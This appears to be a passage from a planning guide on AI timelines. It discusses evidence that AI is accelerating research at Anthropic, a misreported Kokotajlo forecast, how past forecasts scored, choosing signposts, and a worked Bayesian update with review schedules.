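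Within weeks, on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) disputed the attribution to AI in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He returned to the objection that Anthropic's researchers probably also had more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, which would put its speed-up at no more than about 1.4.

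Some people had expected the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He changed his own views only slightly, and thinks anyone who needed a major change had made a mistake earlier. That is a little harsh, since METR was the first outside group to see the internal data, but a planner who makes a large revision should ask which earlier evidence they had ignored.

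### How one forecast became "AGI in 2034"

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, and a date of 2034 was still circulating in October. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, wrote that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034. But the same article also gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and places autonomous coding in the early 2030s.

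The AI Futures Project had published a correction on 27 January, naming the *Washington Post* among others. Its records contradict both the start and end dates of the supposed change. 2027 was a most likely year, whereas Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. He had therefore moved his median by less than three years, not the seven years given in the headline.

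The later date was probably not Kokotajlo's. The group's website showed its new model's results with Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers mistook them for Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project explains that those results came from setting every parameter to its median, which can give a very different date from the median of many simulations. Both forecasters also adjust the model's output before stating what they believe.

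By October the story was also out of date, because the group had moved its dates earlier in April and August. A planner who believed the headline and moved the example forecast's median to the end of 2034 would think a five-year project had a better than even chance of finishing in time. Without that change, the chance is 38%. Before changing any weights, it is worth finding the original forecast and checking its milestone, its date, whose view it is, and whether the number is a median or a most likely year.

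### How recent forecasts scored

Todd compared forecasts with events in October 2026, and most of the misses were in the same direction.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
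| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The errors varied a lot in size. The time horizon and revenue milestones came at least five to eight months early, while the FrontierMath milestone came more than three years before Todd's forecast, which was already more optimistic than most. But Todd's median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, now looks too high.

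Todd was too slow partly because he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also underestimated small gains in low benchmark scores. On the curve that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

Forecasters who have learned from these misses have already moved their dates earlier, so shifting their new forecasts again would count the same evidence twice. A forecast from before 2026 is a better candidate for adjustment. The scores are also weak evidence about transformative AI itself, because the largest misses were on tests with checkable answers.

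### Choosing signposts

Early in 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that its author found plausible, then looked for events that would happen on only one of them. On the fast path, agents would handle open-ended work lasting hours, spending on data centres would keep multiplying, and there would be about one major breakthrough a year. On the slow path, AI would improve mainly at well-defined problems.

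The method is good, but several of its indicators have no threshold. People could argue for years about whether a model "consistently wows people". The post predicted that the most important indicator, how much AI speeds up AI research, might be invisible outside the leading companies, but METR's report has made it partly visible.

A signpost should be much more likely in one scenario than in the others, and the planner should be able to see it in time to act. These rules exclude some popular choices:

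- Staff surveys. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence, partly because it was small and people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.
- Benchmarks that are nearly full. FrontierMath can hardly rise above 94%, so it can no longer separate fast progress from slow.
- Public models alone. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

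AI companies' combined revenue can also accelerate without any company's growth rate rising. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and 10-fold every year, their total grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

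The thresholds below are examples, and each uses two measures so that one odd number can't trigger a change of plan.

| Scenario | Signpost | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2029 | By July 2027, AI leads more than half of Anthropic's research and development, and an outside evaluator finds that AI has at least tripled some company's rate of progress | Start emergency preparations and approve no new project longer than two years unless it is exceptionally good |
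| Arrival in 2030–34 | By January 2029, AI has less than tripled progress anywhere, and it still does poorly at work that computers can't check | Move money towards projects of three to five years |
| Stall | The leading AI companies' revenue less than doubles in a year, and METR's time horizon takes more than 12 months to double | Build for the long run, but keep watching for a new method |
| Deliberate slowdown | Leading developers accept limits that outsiders can verify, and use less computing power to develop new models | Postpone deadlines by the length of the agreement, and prepare for its collapse |

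Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers data for the first and last rows. It reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Until that monitoring begins, an outsider would have trouble verifying that an announced slowdown was happening.

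People can disagree about whether even a precise threshold has been met. Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already met it. The plan should therefore name the person who decides whether a signpost has appeared.

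A detailed scenario can also serve as a signpost. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. An average like this can hide large differences between measures. By September, for example, revenue was ahead of the scenario.

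### A worked update

Bayes' rule turns a signpost into new weights. For each scenario:

new weight = old weight × chance of the signpost in that scenario ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the scenarios. The example forecast starts in January 2027, so it should already reflect METR's November report, and the planner needs new evidence. Suppose the review date is 1 January 2028 and transformative AI has not arrived. The signpost is an outside evaluator's finding that AI has at least tripled some company's rate of progress. The planner decided in advance that this finding would be 60% likely by the review date if transformative AI were coming by the end of 2029, 30% likely if it were coming in 2030 to 2034, and 10% likely otherwise.

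| | By the end of 2029 | 2030–34 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in January 2027 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Weight after 2027 passes without arrival | 37% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Chance of the signpost | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight × chance (total 34.8%) | 22.2% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| **New weight if the signpost appears** | **64%** | **27%** | **9%** |
| **New weight if it does not** | **23%** | **34%** | **43%** |

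The second row removes the chance of arrival in 2027, as a forecast should once that year passes without it. The last row uses the chances of not seeing the signpost, which are 40%, 70% and 90%. Not seeing it is also evidence, and here it cuts the weight on early arrival by more than a third.

If the scores of the three plans compared earlier still hold in 2028, either result would change which one to choose. If we know only that 2027 has passed, the mixed plan is still best, with a value of 7. If the signpost appears, betting on fast becomes the best choice, with a value of about 7.6. If it doesn't, building for the long run is best, at about 8.2.

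Doubts about the evidence belong in the third row. If the evaluator could see only redacted data and might easily be wrong, the planner might put the chances of such a finding at 60%, 40% and 30%. The weight on early arrival then rises only from 37% to 50%, and the mixed plan remains best.

A planner can easily count one finding several times. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast and many commentators wrote about it. If a planner updated on METR's finding and then again on a forecast that only repeated it, the weight on early arrival would rise from 64% to 81%. The second source justifies a further update only for the new information it adds.

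The planner can also use this arithmetic to check their own honesty. Before the review, there is a 35% chance that the estimate will move to 64% and a 65% chance that it will move to 23%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the current 37%. A planner who already feels sure that the next report will shorten their timelines has reason to shorten them now.

### Setting review dates

How often to review the plan depends on how fast the situation could change and how quickly the planner could act. Under the example forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives between two reviews is about 6% if they are three months apart and 21% if they are a year apart. A foundation that can approve grants every quarter should probably review its weights every quarter, which is also how often the AI Futures Project tentatively aims to update its forecasts. The student could review them before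 each term. The accountant, whose plan is much the same under all three sets of weights, needs to review them only once a year.

A signpost should also trigger an early review, but warnings can come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months later. If a preparation takes six months, its threshold therefore needs to be well below the level at which the preparation becomes essential.

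### Lurching and never moving

Kokotajlo pushed his median date for AGI back by more than three years between January 2025 and January 2026, then brought it forward in April. A student who left university in January 2025, returned in January 2026 and left again that November would have neither a degree nor much experience. Each decision might have looked reasonable on the day, but the student would have made the mistake of ignoring how much progress each switch would lose.

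In the worked update, betting on fast beats the mixed plan by only about 0.6, so a planner who would lose more than that by switching should stay with the mixed plan. It also helps to take reversible steps quickly and wait before taking irreversible ones. A foundation could have asked its grantees for emergency plans on the day METR's report came out. It could have waited a month for critics to read the report before selling its endowment, and would have seen Tadepalli's objection in that time.

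Never revising a plan is harder to notice, because each decision to wait can sound prudent. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, when he assumed that people drawn to AI were biased towards short timelines. He then moved it earlier five times, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031, and later moved it back to 2035. He was at least revising his forecast, but five moves in a row in the same direction suggest that the early ones were too small, especially since a median should move later as time passes without AGI.

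People who don't want to revise the plan can also explain away each signpost as it appears. When a model passes the chosen test, for example, they may decide that the test was never a good one. Sometimes they are right, so the plan should allow for that, but it should require whoever leads the review to write down which of the original probabilities was wrong and what it should have been. If every signpost for early arrival has appeared and the weight on early arrival is still 50%, the weights are no longer a forecast.
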